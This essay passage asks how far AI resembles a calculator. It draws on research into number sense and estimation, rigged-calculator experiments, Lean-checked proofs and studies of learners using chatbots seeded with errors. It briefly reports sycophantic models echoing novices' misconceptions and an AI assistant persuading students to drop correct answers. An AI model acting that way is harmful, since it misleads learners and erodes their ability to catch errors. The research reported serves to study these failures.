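The experiments with rigged calculators allow a rough estimate of how much the measured changes in arithmetic would affect students' ability to notice errors. In the first study by LaCour and colleagues, a student whose numeracy was one standard deviation higher had about 2.5 times the odds of becoming suspicious. Suppose numeracy causes suspicion and calculation skill in school has the same effect. A student with a 20% chance of noticing an error would then have a 22% chance after a gain of 0.137 standard deviations, and an 18% chance after a loss of 0.152. Changes as small as those in the trials would hardly affect detection.

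That guess covers only the part of error detection that depends on skill. A pupil who has spent a year with a calculator that was always right may be just as good at subtraction as a pupil who hasn't used one, but much less inclined to question the calculator's answers.

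## What is number sense, and what keeps it alive when a machine does the sums?

To question a calculator, a pupil needs some idea of what the answer should be and the habit of checking the display against it. Mathematics teachers call this combination number sense. Psychologists use the same term for an innate ability, which does little to help a pupil notice a faulty calculator's mistakes.

### An inborn sense and a learned one

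The mathematician Tobias Dantzig introduced the term "number sense" in 1930, and the psychologist Stanislas Dehaene popularised it in a 1997 book. Dehaene meant the ability to judge roughly how many things there are without counting them. Infants have a crude form of this ability, which improves through childhood. Adults can tell about 100 dots from 115 at a glance.

That 15% difference happens to match the error in the first study by LaCour and colleagues, where the calculator gave 648 for 6,766 ÷ 12 instead of about 564. An adult could probably just barely tell a crowd of 648 people from a crowd of 564. But a student with a calculator sees the numeral 648 and has nothing to compare it with, so she can tell that it is too large only if she knows something about dividing by 12.

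McIntosh, Reys and colleagues (1997), in *Number sense in school mathematics*, describe the learned kind of number sense as a general understanding of numbers and operations, plus the ability and inclination to use it flexibly. People who have it expect results to make sense. They keep judging whether an answer is reasonable, and if it isn't what they expected, they return to the problem to try to find out why.

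Each part of this definition of number sense matters for catching a wrong display. Someone who understands division but never thinks about the result will accept 648. Robert Reys, who co-wrote the book, had learned from his good estimators that noticing the conflict isn't enough either.

### Several ways to check one answer

Suppose a calculator shows 648 for 6,766 ÷ 12. A pupil can test that answer with much less work than it takes to find the right one by long division. The long division takes three rounds of dividing, multiplying and subtracting to reach 563, and two more for two decimal places.

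| Check | Working | What she needs to know | Does it expose 648? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round up to an easy multiple of 12 | 7,200 ÷ 12 = 600, so the answer is below 600 | 6 × 12 = 72, place value, and that dividing a smaller number gives a smaller result | Yes |
| Round down, then adjust | 6,600 ÷ 12 = 550, and the remaining 166 adds about 14 | 66 ÷ 12 = 5.5, and how to split a division into parts | Yes |
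| Multiply back | 648 × 12 = 6,480 + 1,296 = 7,776, not 6,766 | That multiplication undoes division | Yes |
| Test for divisibility | 6 + 7 + 6 + 6 = 25, which is not a multiple of 3, so the answer is not a whole number | The rule for multiples of 3, and that every multiple of 12 is one | Yes |
| Divide by 10 instead | 6,766 ÷ 10 is about 677, so the answer is below 677 | Place value | No |
| Compare last digits | 8 × 2 = 16, and 6,766 also ends in 6 | That multiplication undoes division | No |

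The first check is probably the most useful for the effort, since it takes one multiplication fact and one comparison. Rounding down is less decisive, because a pupil who stops at 550 knows only that the answer is higher, which doesn't rule out 648. To rule it out, she has to see that the leftover 166 cannot add nearly 100 to the answer.

Multiplying back takes more work, but she doesn't have to judge how close is close enough. She could even do it on the faulty calculator. If the calculator added 15% to every result, it would show 648 × 12 as about 8,942, which is even further from 6,766. The divisibility check works only if the display shows exactly 648, so it would not catch 648.4.

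The two checks that fail here work well on other errors. Comparing last digits shows that 1994 minus 1942 can't be 60. Dividing by 10 would have exposed the error in the later studies by LaCour's team, where the calculator gave about 1,240 for the same division. Levin (1981) uses a similar check on 0.0034 × 64,534 in *Estimation techniques for arithmetic*. The first number is less than a hundredth and the second is less than 100,000, so the product must be less than 1,000, and anyone who gets 2,194.156 must have mistyped something.

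All these checks are quick only for people who already know the facts behind them. A pupil who has to work out 6 × 12 by adding, or who isn't sure how 72 ÷ 12 relates to 7,200 ÷ 12, may take as long to check a sum as to do it. Others know the facts but don't think of estimating. Cochran and Dugger (2013), in *Taking the Guesswork out of Computational Estimation*, gave 26 pupils at an American private school questions that called for rough answers. Rounding was their most common method, but exact calculation came second. "I am always exact out of habit," said one sixth-grader, who had correctly halved $325.72 to the cent.

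A bad estimate can also make a right answer look wrong. Another pupil had to estimate how many rows a theatre needs for 374 seats, with about six seats in each row. He divided 370 by 10, which gives 37 rows, and thought his answer was reasonable. The theatre needs about 62. If he trusted his estimate, he would reject a calculator's correct answer.

Unlike George Immerzeel, Levin thought that children could estimate without quick recall of basic arithmetic. To multiply 0.7 by 0.5, for example, a child can picture a line, take 70% of it, then half of that, and see that the result is about a third of the original. Levin's team wrote computer games in which children hit a hidden or visible shark by matching numbers to positions on a line. Within ten games, ten-year-olds' first guesses on a single line were usually within 3%. This shows that children can quickly learn to place numbers on a line,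 but not that they would use lines to check a calculator.

### How many pupils could make these checks?

McIntosh's team tested number sense in pupils aged 8 to 14 from Australia, the United States, Sweden and Taiwan. Pupils had about 30 seconds for each question and could not write down their working. Many lacked knowledge they would need to check an answer. Only 52% of Australian and 30% of American 12-year-olds recognised that the sum of two three-digit numbers has three or four digits. Among 14-year-olds told that 93 × 134 = 12,462, 47% of the Australians and 34% of the Americans correctly found 93 × 135. The researchers drew the pupils from one school district in each country, so these figures cannot be used to rank the countries.

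Some of the results look worse than they are. Only 25% of Australian and 29% of American 12-year-olds chose 390 as the best estimate for 18 × 19 when offered 290, 390 and 490, fewer than would be expected from guessing. But the exact answer is 342, so 290 is 52 too low and 390 is 48 too high, which makes 290 a good estimate too.

The Australian and American pupils also took a test of mental arithmetic. Its correlation with number sense rose from about 0.6 at age eight to 0.83 in Australia and 0.88 in the United States at 14. Part of that rise may come from the number sense test itself, which measured older pupils more consistently. When American pupils took it twice, their two scores correlated at 0.72 at age 12 and at 0.89 at age 14. Dividing each correlation with mental arithmetic by the square root of this reliability gives an estimate of what it would be if the number sense test were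 free of random error:

age 12: 0.77 / √0.72 ≈ 0.91

age 14: 0.88 / √0.89 ≈ 0.93

So by age 12 the two abilities were almost inseparable in the American sample. Written arithmetic is a poorer guide to number sense. McIntosh and colleagues cite earlier research in which pupils' skill at calculating with fractions and decimals often hid misconceptions about these numbers. The pooled trials of calculators mostly tested calculation, so they could have missed a change in number sense.

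A correlation doesn't show that mental arithmetic produces number sense, since bright or well-taught pupils may be better at both. The book summarises better evidence from a year-long experiment in which Zvia Markovits and Judith Sowder taught seventh-graders special units on the size of numbers, mental calculation and estimation. The pupils became more likely to choose methods that reflected number sense, and the change lasted.

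### A curriculum without written methods

Unlike most calculator trials, the Calculator-Aware Number project, which ran from 1985 to 1989, changed the arithmetic lessons as well. Hilary Shuard and her team worked with teachers in four clusters of primary schools in England and Wales. Every child always had a calculator and decided when to use it. Teachers did not teach the standard written methods, such as long division. Children did what they could in their heads, used the calculator for the rest, and explained their methods to one another.

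They also used the calculator to explore. One young child wanted to know what to subtract from 67 to leave 18. The child guessed 40, saw that 67 − 40 leaves 27, and tried a larger number. *Towards a calculator-aware number curriculum* (Ruthven, 2009) describes a sequence of activities for children who still add 10 by counting on their fingers. They first add 10 to various numbers on the calculator and look at what changes. Then they predict each answer before pressing the keys, and finally they try to beat someone who is using a calculator.

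Critics doubted that children learned much from this use of calculators. Helvia Bierhoff complained that pupils who used a calculator to continue the pattern 91, 81, 71 contributed hardly more than if the teacher had dictated the answers. Ruthven replies that how much they learn depends on the task. A pupil can continue the pattern by eye without realising that each step subtracts 10, but she has to realise this to set a calculator to produce the pattern by itself.

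In one cluster of schools, the project's first pupils did better in mathematics than pupils elsewhere, and the second group did better by a smaller margin. Shuard's team warned that these comparisons might mislead because conditions in the schools differed so much. The project ended just as England and Wales introduced a national curriculum, so teachers brought back written methods and sometimes forbade calculators. They still tried to keep much of the project's approach.

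Ruthven and two colleagues then followed children who started at these schools after the project had ended, and compared them with children at similar schools that had never taken part. At age seven, the children in the former project schools were more likely to have high marks in mathematics, and also more likely to have low ones. Teachers' comments suggested this was because investigations stretched the children who were doing well but gave struggling children less structured help. By age 11 this pattern had disappeared, and the two groups did not differ substantially in national assessments or in special tests of number concepts.

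They did differ in how they calculated. The researchers interviewed some of the pupils as they solved problems by any method they liked.

| | Former project schools (29 pupils) | Comparison schools (27 pupils) |
|---|---|---|
| Solved every problem mentally | 38% | 19% |
| Used a written method or calculator more than once | 24% | 52% |
| Used a powerful mental strategy to find the cost of five 19p stamps | 55% | 22% |

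The groups are small. The first row compares 11 pupils with 5, and chance alone would produce a gap that large more than one time in ten. Chance is a less likely explanation for the gaps in the other two rows. Together, the results suggest that children from the former project schools calculated more in their heads.

On the stamps problem, 7 of the 29 pupils from former project schools used a calculator, compared with 9 of the 27 others. This is evidence against the critics' prediction that children with calculators would use them whenever they could.

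The strategies pupils use matter for catching errors. A pupil who works out the cost of the stamps as five 20s less 5 rounds to an easy number and then adjusts, and she could use the same method to discover that 648 is wrong. Someone who multiplies 19 by 5 in columns gets the same answer without practising rounding and adjusting.

Reviewers describe these results differently. Hodgen and colleagues, citing Ruthven's 1998 article on the interviews, write that the pupils understood arithmetic better and were more fluent in it than a control group. Ruthven's own 2009 account supports the claim about fluency, at least in mental calculation, but reports no substantial difference on the tests of number concepts. Cambridge Mathematics' *How does the use of calculators in primary schools affect mathematics learning?* (2017) also finds no clear overall long-term effect on results, though it reports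 that an Australian project improved children's grasp of place value.

Equal attainment at 11 is still informative, because few studies of calculators cover so many years. Serious damage from early and frequent use should have shown up in these schools. But the researchers did not assign children to schools at random, and by then the children were learning written methods too. The follow-up therefore can't show what happens when a school gives up written arithmetic for good.

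### Making sense of a correct answer

Pupils who were good at mental arithmetic could not always interpret a calculator's display. In the same follow-up, the researchers asked how many 42-seat coaches 313 people would need and how many seats would be left over. About 60% of pupils used a calculator at some point, most often to divide 313 by 42, which gives 7.452380952.

A girl whom Ruthven calls Karen saw "loads of numbers" and typed the division again. She got the same result, so she tried 42 ÷ 313. Researchers using rigged calculators would have counted her retyping as suspicion, but the answer she doubted was correct. Damon took 7.4 to mean seven coaches with four spare places.

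Other pupils multiplied 42 by 7, got 294, and saw that this was 19 short of 313. They typically concluded that there would be seven coaches and 19 spare places, when 19 people would have no seat. Joanne avoided the decimals. She tried 12 coaches, then 10, then 8, multiplying by 42 each time, and found that eight coaches hold 336 people, leaving 23 places empty.

Joanne used the calculator even to multiply 42 by 10, which she could easily have done in her head. Ruthven thinks this left her free to concentrate on what the numbers meant. Leaving a sum to the machine can therefore help a pupil judge the result, as long as she keeps track of what she is trying to find out.

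### Trying before pressing the keys

The follow-up cannot separate the effect of mental practice from the effects of everything else that was unusual about the project's schools. Researchers can isolate that effect by running experiments in which they assign participants to different kinds of practice.

In the experiment by Rittle-Johnson and Kmicikewycz, only children who were weak at multiplication did worse after using calculators. In the class period before the test, according to Vanderbilt University's *Calculator + math skills = A-OK* (2008), some third-graders worked out the answers themselves while others read them from a calculator. All of them checked their answers with a calculator. The children who read the answers from the calculator got through more problems and made fewer errors.

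Rittle-Johnson concluded that children should learn to calculate on their own before they use calculators. The experiment also supports a less restrictive rule, since even the children who worked out the answers had calculators on their desks. Trying each problem before seeing the answer helped the beginners. They may have learned more than the answers they practised, because the test included new problems, but a single lesson can't show how long the benefit lasts.

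Pyke, LeFevre and Isaacs (2008), in *Why Do The Math?*, looked more closely at what people learn this way. So that nobody would already know the answers, they used "alphabet arithmetic", in which A + 4 = E because E comes four letters after A. Each of 32 undergraduates practised six problems mentally and another six on a laptop that worked as an alphabet calculator. They did every problem 36 times and saw the correct answer on the screen each time.

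On tests without the calculator, the students got 90.5% of answers right after mental practice and 86.4% after calculator practice. The difference came from the problems they had practised, and on new problems the two kinds of practice gave similar results. After mental practice, the students answered "+4" problems about as fast as "+2" problems, which suggests that they were remembering the answers. After calculator practice, "+4" problems still took longer, as they would if the students were counting through the letters. So mental practice improved their memory for particular facts, not their general ability to calculate. The students were adults who could already count through the alphabet, which may be why mental practice gave them no advantage on new problems, though it may have given the third-graders one.

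The students did not realise that they were learning less with the calculator than with mental practice. At the end of practice, they estimated that they had memorised 3.9 of the six facts with the calculator and 3.3 without it. These estimates may exaggerate their mistake, because when they reported after each problem whether they knew the answer from memory, there was no significant difference between the two methods.

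A calculator need not prevent this kind of learning. In *Expediting arithmetic automaticity* (Pyke, Bourque and LeFevre, 2018), people learned new arithmetic facts and could either recall each answer or compute it. Some had to compute mentally, some had an ordinary calculator, and some had a calculator with scrambled keys. The scrambled-key group remembered the most. The researchers argue that an awkward tool gives people a reason to search their memory first, and that each attempt strengthens the memory.

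The attempt has to come before the calculation starts. Once people had begun to compute an answer, in their heads or on a calculator, they rarely stopped because they had remembered it. This may help explain why making students wait four seconds for a rigged calculator's answer did not make them more suspicious, since they had already pressed the keys when the wait began.

In *Beyond Computation*, Yeo builds estimation into lessons for primary pupils in Singapore. Each pupil writes down an estimate and the reasons for it before using the calculator, and later works out how far it was from the final answer. Pupils write in pen to make them less tempted to change the estimate afterwards. Yeo offers no trial of the method, but writing the estimate down addresses a weakness of silent estimates, which pupils can forget or revise as soon as they see the display.

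### Practice, choice and the lessons around them

Pupils in the follow-up kept calculating mentally, and the best explanation is that they did it regularly, decided for themselves when to use the machine, and had lessons designed around both practice and choice. The evidence for practice is the strongest because it includes experiments. The evidence for choice comes from a comparison of schools and from what Ruthven learned about their teaching. In the comparison schools, daily rounds of quick questions taught pupils to do a sum fast or abandon it, and pupils had little experience deciding when to use a calculator. Teachers in the former project schools gave pupils time to improve their mental methods and expected them to use calculators responsibly.

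Giving children a choice without that preparation could easily fail. The experiment with scrambled keys suggests that people search their memory less when an easier method is available, and an ordinary calculator is always easier for a child who doesn't know her tables. Ruthven warns that schools cannot simply add calculators to a conventional curriculum. *The calculator analogy* (Voinea, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) reviews the wider research and likewise finds the largest gains where schools designed the curriculum around the calculator.

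Weak pupils need the most help with number sense, because they lose the most by reading answers from a calculator and know the fewest facts they could use to check them.

A child who tries a calculation herself before checking it on a calculator still gets no practice in doubting the display if she always corrects her answer to match. Ruthven, like Cockcroft's committee, suggests reversing the calculation, which gives her a reason to believe the answer besides the calculator's display.

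## How far is AI like a calculator?

A pupil can check a subtraction with addition but has no equivalent way to check an essay. Even so, people who build AI and many who teach with it often compare it to the calculator.

### The case for the comparison

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has compared AI to a calculator for years. The Japan Times (2023) reported that he told students in Tokyo that ChatGPT was "sort of like a calculator for words", and that schools would have to change how they teach and evaluate students. In the Harvard Gazette's *Did student or ChatGPT write that paper?* (2024), he recalled that people had wanted to ban calculators because pupils would cheat on their homework, and called the reaction overblown. Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Stanford dropout Sam Altman says college is 'not working great'* (2025) quotes him describing AI as "just a new tool that exists in the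 tool chain". But Voinea and colleagues also quote him calling AI "a more extreme version" of the calculator, with more extreme benefits.

*AI Can Transform the Classroom Just Like the Calculator*, an opinion piece by educators in Scientific American, starts from the 1970s survey in which 72% opposed giving every seventh-grader a calculator. It argues that calculators went on to broaden mathematics teaching, and that schools can use AI to broaden teaching too if they design assignments expecting students to use it. It also claims, without offering data, that today's high school students understand graphing calculators better than engineering undergraduates did a generation ago.

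Kristen Howard, a librarian with a doctorate in history, makes a more careful case in an article for the American Historical Association (2026). Howard says mathematics teachers solved the problem by having pupils work by hand first and giving them calculators once "they can recognize a wrong answer when they see one". Howard argues that history students should likewise learn to read sources closely before they use AI.

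This is sensible advice, and it fits the experiment in which third-graders who were weak at multiplication did better after trying each problem themselves. But the premise about calculators is doubtful. The American undergraduates who used rigged calculators had presumably learned arithmetic by hand, yet they accepted most of the wrong answers, including very large errors. Mathematics teaching adapted well enough that pupils went on learning arithmetic, but there is little sign that it taught them to catch a calculator's mistakes.

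### Input, transformation and output

Voinea and colleagues think the comparison is a useful start but misses something important. They divide the use of a tool into three stages: the user provides an input, the tool transforms it, and the user interprets and checks the output. A calculator takes over only the middle stage.

Their example is a restaurant bill. Suppose four friends owe $96 and one of them types 96 ÷ 4. She has to identify the total, decide to divide, and work out what 24 means. If she multiplies by mistake and gets 384, she can see that one person's share can't be larger than the whole bill. With a chatbot, she can upload a photo of the receipt and ask what everyone owes. If it misreads the total as $69 and tells each person to pay $17.25, she may miss the mistake because she never looked at the total on the receipt.

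A language model can therefore take over all three stages, from framing the problem to explaining the result. A student can still frame her own question and ask for help with one step, but Voinea and colleagues argue that handing over everything has become easy. A calculator could not set up the sum for her, although she could always have asked a friend to do it.

A student who keeps the first and last stages may not use them well. The pupils who had to fit 313 people into coaches handled both stages themselves, and some still misread the result. The three stages show where a user could notice an error, but not how often she does.

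Voinea and colleagues also summarise the calculator trials and find "no evidence of global skill erosion across grades or ability levels". This is a fair description of the averages, but it omits the loss Hembree found in Grade 4. It also goes beyond the data on lasting and general effects. Ellington could not analyse transfer, the use of a skill in new settings, because too few studies had measured it. The trials support only the narrower claim that a few weeks or months of calculator use alongside ordinary lessons did not, on average, weaken arithmetic on paper.

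Even that narrower result comes from classes where pupils still handled the input and output and teachers still taught the transformation, so it is poor evidence about students who hand all three to a machine.

### Features that affect checking

Critics of the comparison have listed many other differences. Rodriguez Louro (2025), in *Generative AI is not a 'calculator for words'*, cites, for example, the electricity, mining and badly paid labour that go into AI. These differences matter to whether people should use AI, but not to whether they will notice its mistakes.

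The table compares six features that affect checking. The calculator record is too optimistic a guide to AI if people will catch a smaller share of AI's errors than it suggests, and too pessimistic if they will catch a larger share.

| Feature | Calculator | AI | As a guide to AI, the calculator record is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who causes errors | Nearly always the user | The user or the tool | Too hopeful about everyday use, perhaps too gloomy about suspicion |
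| Regularity of errors | The same keys give the same result | Answers can vary from run to run | Mostly too hopeful |
| Cheap independent check | Nearly always | For some tasks only | Too hopeful for most prose, too gloomy for proofs and some code |
| Scope | One stage, in mathematics | Every stage, in most subjects | Too hopeful |
| Arguments for the answer | None | Fluent explanations | Too hopeful for novices |
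| Speed of change | Very slow | New versions every few months | Too hopeful about learning where the tool fails, too gloomy if errors become rare |

A calculator usually goes wrong because someone presses the wrong key, and retyping the sum fixes the error, but a chatbot can give a wrong answer to a clear question. In this respect the rigged calculators were more like AI than like ordinary calculators, which makes those experiments harder to dismiss as unrealistic. They may still exaggerate how readily people defer to AI, because the students had almost no reason to suspect a calculator, whereas most people have heard that chatbots make things up.

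AI can also correct some of the user's mistakes. Tamika, who got $61.15 for a 60-cent bag of chips and a $1.15 cookie, would almost certainly have got $1.75 if she had asked a chatbot in words. Jackson (2025), in *LLMs are not calculators*, gives an example from programming. A language model asked to write software for sharing posts with friends will correctly assume that users may see their own posts, even if the instructions contradict this. But Jackson, a computer scientist at MIT, warns that models often fill such gaps wrongly too.

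AI's errors are irregular, which makes it harder to learn when to expect them. Jackson asked GPT-5.1, a model from late 2025, whether adding a number to a phone book and then removing it always leaves the phone book as it was. It doesn't if the number was already there. On one run, the model's answer missed this case. On another, the answer included it, but only after wrongly listing some conditions as sufficient.

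Because a chatbot's answers vary, asking again can expose errors, which it could not do on the rigged calculator. Suppose a chatbot gives wrong answers 10% of the time. If each run has an independent 10% chance of error, a second run will repeat a wrong answer at most 10% of the time, so comparing the two answers exposes at least 90% of errors. If the chatbot gets the same 10% of questions wrong in the same way every time, asking again exposes none. Real models fall between these cases, and a novice who receives two different answers still has to choose one.

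Jackson also uses a distinction from computer science between the effort of finding an answer and the effort of checking it. Someone looking for a combination of 30 yes-or-no choices that satisfies a set of rules may have to try over a billion combinations, but can test a proposed one in moments. Long division is also easier to check than to do, though the gap is smaller. The same is true of some work by AI, since programmers can run tests on code and readers can look up references. But an answer can also mislead by leaving something out. Jackson's students insisted that their course's software framework lacked certain features, which a web search would have found immediately.

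The difference in scope is probably the most serious. Jackson observes that calculators never took over estimation. In the 1970s both sides of the dispute could name estimation as the skill that would protect pupils. A chatbot will estimate 6,766 ÷ 12 for anyone who asks and will also say whether its own answer is reasonable, so a pupil can hand over the checking as well as the sum.

A tool with a wide scope can also do damage that its user doesn't see, whereas a calculator's mistake at least appears on the display. Jackson's course staff recommended a coding tool that let students control which files the AI worked with, and warned them against more automated tools such as Cursor. Almost 80% of the students seem to have used the automated tools anyway, and these broke the framework underneath their projects, apparently without the students noticing.

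Jackson suggests using AI's range for checking, for instance by asking a model to criticise a solution the student wrote by hand. This can work well for someone who can judge the criticism. But if the same model produced the solution, its approval adds little, for the same reason that Goldman's thousand disciples added nothing to their master's opinion.

Rodriguez Louro points out that calculators do not persuade, whereas the AI assistant in the experiments by Jones and colleagues talked many students out of correct answers. An explanation gives an expert more to examine. Jackson, for example, could see that the conditions in the phone-book answer were insufficient, but a novice may only find them convincing. *TEAS* (2026), a proposed standard for AI in education, cites research in which students overestimated their ability to spot AI's errors and used inadequate methods to check for them.

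*TEAS* also warns that a model's abilities can change unpredictably when its maker updates it. A calculator from 1976 still adds as it did then, so its past accuracy is good evidence that it will be accurate now. A new version of a chatbot will usually make fewer mistakes than the old one, but knowing the old one's weaknesses may not help users find the mistakes that remain. Research findings can become outdated for the same reason. Basic calculators hardly changed between Hembree's analysis and Ellington's, but by the time a trial of a chatbot is published, few people may still use the version it tested.

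### When a machine can check the answer

For some tasks, people can check AI's work more thoroughly than pupils ever checked a calculator's. For example, on 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge produced the proof with Claude, the company's AI, in Lean, a language for proofs. Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that a computer can check such a proof exhaustively, down to the basic rules of logic.

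The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis is 17 million lines long. Someone reading one line a second for eight hours a day would need about 590 days to finish it. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, records that one checking program took 28 minutes.

A day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. (Mathlib is Lean's main library of mathematics.) Volunteers had run the proof through several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages. Breitner (2026) explains in *Riemann con leche* that any checker may have a bug, and people found several in 2026, but two independent checkers are unlikely to have the same one. This is the independence that Goldman wanted from experts. Breitner also wrote a checker that comes with a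 proof that it cannot accept a false proof.

None of these programs can check whether the theorem they verified is what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) uses Fermat's Last Theorem to show how easily a formal statement can go wrong. The theorem is that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Someone might write this in Lean for all "natural numbers", which looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

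That mistake would show up, because no proof of a false statement would pass. A statement that is too easy is more dangerous. If someone accidentally required a and b to be equal, a valid proof would pass but would prove a much weaker theorem. Xena reports that OpenAI released 290 results with Lean code in October 2026, and that in about 38 cases the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did, but a reader who knew only that the paper came with checked code could easily have assumed so.

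There was little danger of this with the Riemann hypothesis. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) had presented a formal statement well before the proof, and experts had vetted the version in Mathlib. According to *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, a map of the code, two short files contain all the release's claims, and the other 175,185 contain the proof.

Those two files still need a knowledgeable reader. The release also proves a more general hypothesis, for which it supplies its own statements. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* goes through them clause by clause and finds places where a "less than" sign keeps out exceptions that would otherwise make the statement false. Only someone who knows about the exceptions can see why the sign is needed. Lean has cut what an expert must check from 17 million lines to about twenty, but a novice can't check those twenty.

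Other statements are much longer. In October 2026 the company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem about symmetry. A reader needs about 5,600 lines of definitions to understand what it proves, and Xena had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the hardest of these carefully.

Programmers have a similar problem. In *Can Large Language Models Help Students Prove Software Correctness?* (2025), students used a language model with Dafny, a programming language whose checker can prove that a program meets its specification. The study recommends that companies using AI this way put their human effort into the specification. It also warns that students' good scores with the model did not necessarily reflect understanding.

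### Essays, diagnoses and legal summaries

Nobody can write a short program that defines a good essay. A program can check the spelling and perhaps the references, but even experts may disagree about whether the argument works. A student who asked for the essay because she couldn't write it is poorly equipped to judge that.

A clerk can check parts of a legal summary, such as whether the cases exist and the quotations match. Checking whether the summary omits an important clause requires reading the whole contract, which is the work the client wanted to avoid. Which clauses are important may also depend on what the client plans to do.

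A diagnosis is easier to check in some ways, because a scan or a blood test may confirm it. Otherwise the doctor may have to wait to see whether the patient recovers. But many patients get better whatever the doctor decides, so recovery is only weak evidence that the diagnosis was right.

In the earlier inequality, p × d × L > c, these tasks have a high c and a low d, because checking takes a lot of effort and a novice's check is unlikely to reveal an error. A machine-checked proof has a low c and a high d once an expert has approved the statement being proved.

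### What if AI becomes as dependable as a calculator?

Hardly anyone checks a calculator's answer to 7,213 × 8,467 by hand, and there is little reason to. If AI becomes equally dependable, teaching people to check its answers might be a waste of time. This objection is stronger now that AI can help prove the Riemann hypothesis, and it is probably already right for many simple questions. As the probability of an error approaches zero, checking stops being worthwhile even for experts.

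But people give a better tool harder and more important work. They have used calculators for the same job for fifty years, but they give AI more to do as its abilities grow. If AI's error rate falls from 5% to 0.5% and people then trust it with tasks where a mistake costs $1,000 instead of $100, the expected loss per task is still $5, and checking is worth as much as before.

A high average score can also hide the most serious errors. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) notes that most failures of AI agents are harmless but some are catastrophic. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) measured, among other things, how consistently agents behave and how well they predict their own errors. It found that reliability had improved more slowly than accuracy, and barely improved on one of its two sets of tasks. Newer models may have narrowed the gap, but a rise in accuracy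 alone doesn't show that they have.

The remaining errors may also be the ones novices are least likely to notice. Howard found that AI tools now rarely invent historical sources, but tend to recommend real documents in distant archives that most students could never visit. A beginner doesn't realise that anything is missing.

Even a perfect tool depends on its user's input. A working calculator gives a wrong average if the user leaves out the brackets. AI will catch many slips of that kind, but it can't allow for a drug allergy that a patient forgot to mention if nothing in the conversation or the records reveals it.

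Finally, people can only learn that a tool is dependable if someone checks it. Suppose a school wants to be 95% confident that a chatbot gets fewer than one answer in a thousand wrong. Someone has to check n randomly chosen answers and find no errors, where

(1 − 0.001)ⁿ < 0.05

which requires about 3,000 answers. A calculator's maker can test a design once and sell it for years. With a chatbot, someone has to repeat the test for each subject and each major update, and that person must be able to recognise a wrong answer.

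## What happens when novices use AI that is sometimes wrong?

Li, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, came close to repeating the rigged-calculator experiments with AI. They built a chatbot to teach introductory statistics and programmed it to make specific factual mistakes about the topics people were studying. Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025), an announcement from Li's university, describes the set-up. The 177 participants, who were college students and adult learners, worked through practice problems and could ask the chatbot for help, use an online textbook or search the web. Each of the chatbot's answers had a button for reporting problems, and the researchers paid a small bonus for reports.

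Even so, participants had on average only about a 15% chance of reporting an error. When they encountered errors, they got 25 to 30% of the practice problems right, compared with 60 to 66% on the same problems for participants whose chatbot made no mistakes.

The reporting rate is very close to the 14% in the first calculator study. The similarity is partly coincidence, because students noticed more of the larger calculator errors and there is no common scale for comparing a wrong sum with a wrong statement about statistics. But the statistics learners, unlike the students with calculators, had been asked to report problems.

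Reports probably understate how many errors people noticed. Even if everyone who reported an error solved the problem, they would account for at most 15 of the 25 to 30 correct answers in every hundred, so at least 10 came from people who reported nothing. Some of them may have doubted the chatbot but not bothered to report it, and others may have solved the problem despite the mistake.

Based on the midpoint of each range, errors still reduced learners' correct answers from about 63 to 28 in every hundred problems, a drop of more than half. The study was quasi-experimental, which usually means that researchers compare groups without fully random assignment. The groups may therefore have differed in other ways, but only a very large difference would explain a gap of 30 points or more.

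### Why learners missed the errors, and who suffered most

Some participants checked an answer only if it conflicted with what they already knew. Li points out that this method fails for people who know little about the subject or hold mistaken beliefs about it. Other participants, especially those new to a topic, assumed that the chatbot knew better. Participants with less trust in it correctly reported more of its errors.

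Waiting for a conflict works worst when the chatbot's answer contains the learner's own misconception. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) argues that sycophantic models, which tend to agree with their users, are particularly harmful to novices for a similar reason. A novice who asks a leading question based on a mistake may get a better-written answer that repeats the mistake.

People with less experience of chatbots and people whose first language wasn't English were less likely to report errors, but accuracy fell most among people with less knowledge of statistics and among women. Missing an error doesn't always do harm, because someone who already knows how to calculate a median can overlook a wrong sentence about medians and still solve the problem. These comparisons are between subgroups of a fairly small study, so they may not hold up in a larger one.

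Undetected errors also lowered participants' self-efficacy, their belief that they could do the work. A learner who gets a problem wrong because of a chatbot's error may conclude that she is bad at statistics, which gives her another reason to defer to the chatbot.

When learners notice a mistake, they may forgive it. In *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* (2026), computer science students who thought their tutor had made a mistake rated the tutor lower, but they usually explained the mistake away or played it down, especially if the tutor corrected it. They reacted much the same way whether they believed the tutor was a person or an AI.

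Li suggests that teachers withhold chatbots while students are first learning a concept and introduce the tools later, for instance when students are preparing for a test. Many people recommend the same order for calculators, but the case for it is stronger with chatbots because a beginner in statistics has little to check the chatbot's answers against.

### Shorter answers, expressions of doubt and warnings

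A follow-up, *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026), tested two changes to the chatbot. One change made its answers shorter. People using that version caught more of the errors that involved a logical fallacy, but they did not consult other resources more often.

Those two results are consistent, because a learner can find a faulty inference by reading the answer itself, and it is easier to find in three sentences than in thirty. But a false definition looks equally plausible at any length. She has to open the textbook to discover that it is false, and shorter answers did not prompt people to do that.

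The other version always expressed uncertainty. People adopted fewer of its wrong answers, but the effects on learning were mixed. Constant hedging doesn't help a novice tell which answers are wrong. Suppose the chatbot is wrong one time in ten, and its hedging leads her to reject three answers in ten at random. Out of 100 answers, she will on average reject 3 wrong ones and 27 right ones. Hedging that varied with the model's confidence would do better, as Steyvers and colleagues found. The follow-up also concludes that learners who stop relying on the chatbot need some other reason to stay engaged. A learner who ignores both the chatbot and the textbook avoids the chatbot's errors but learns nothing.

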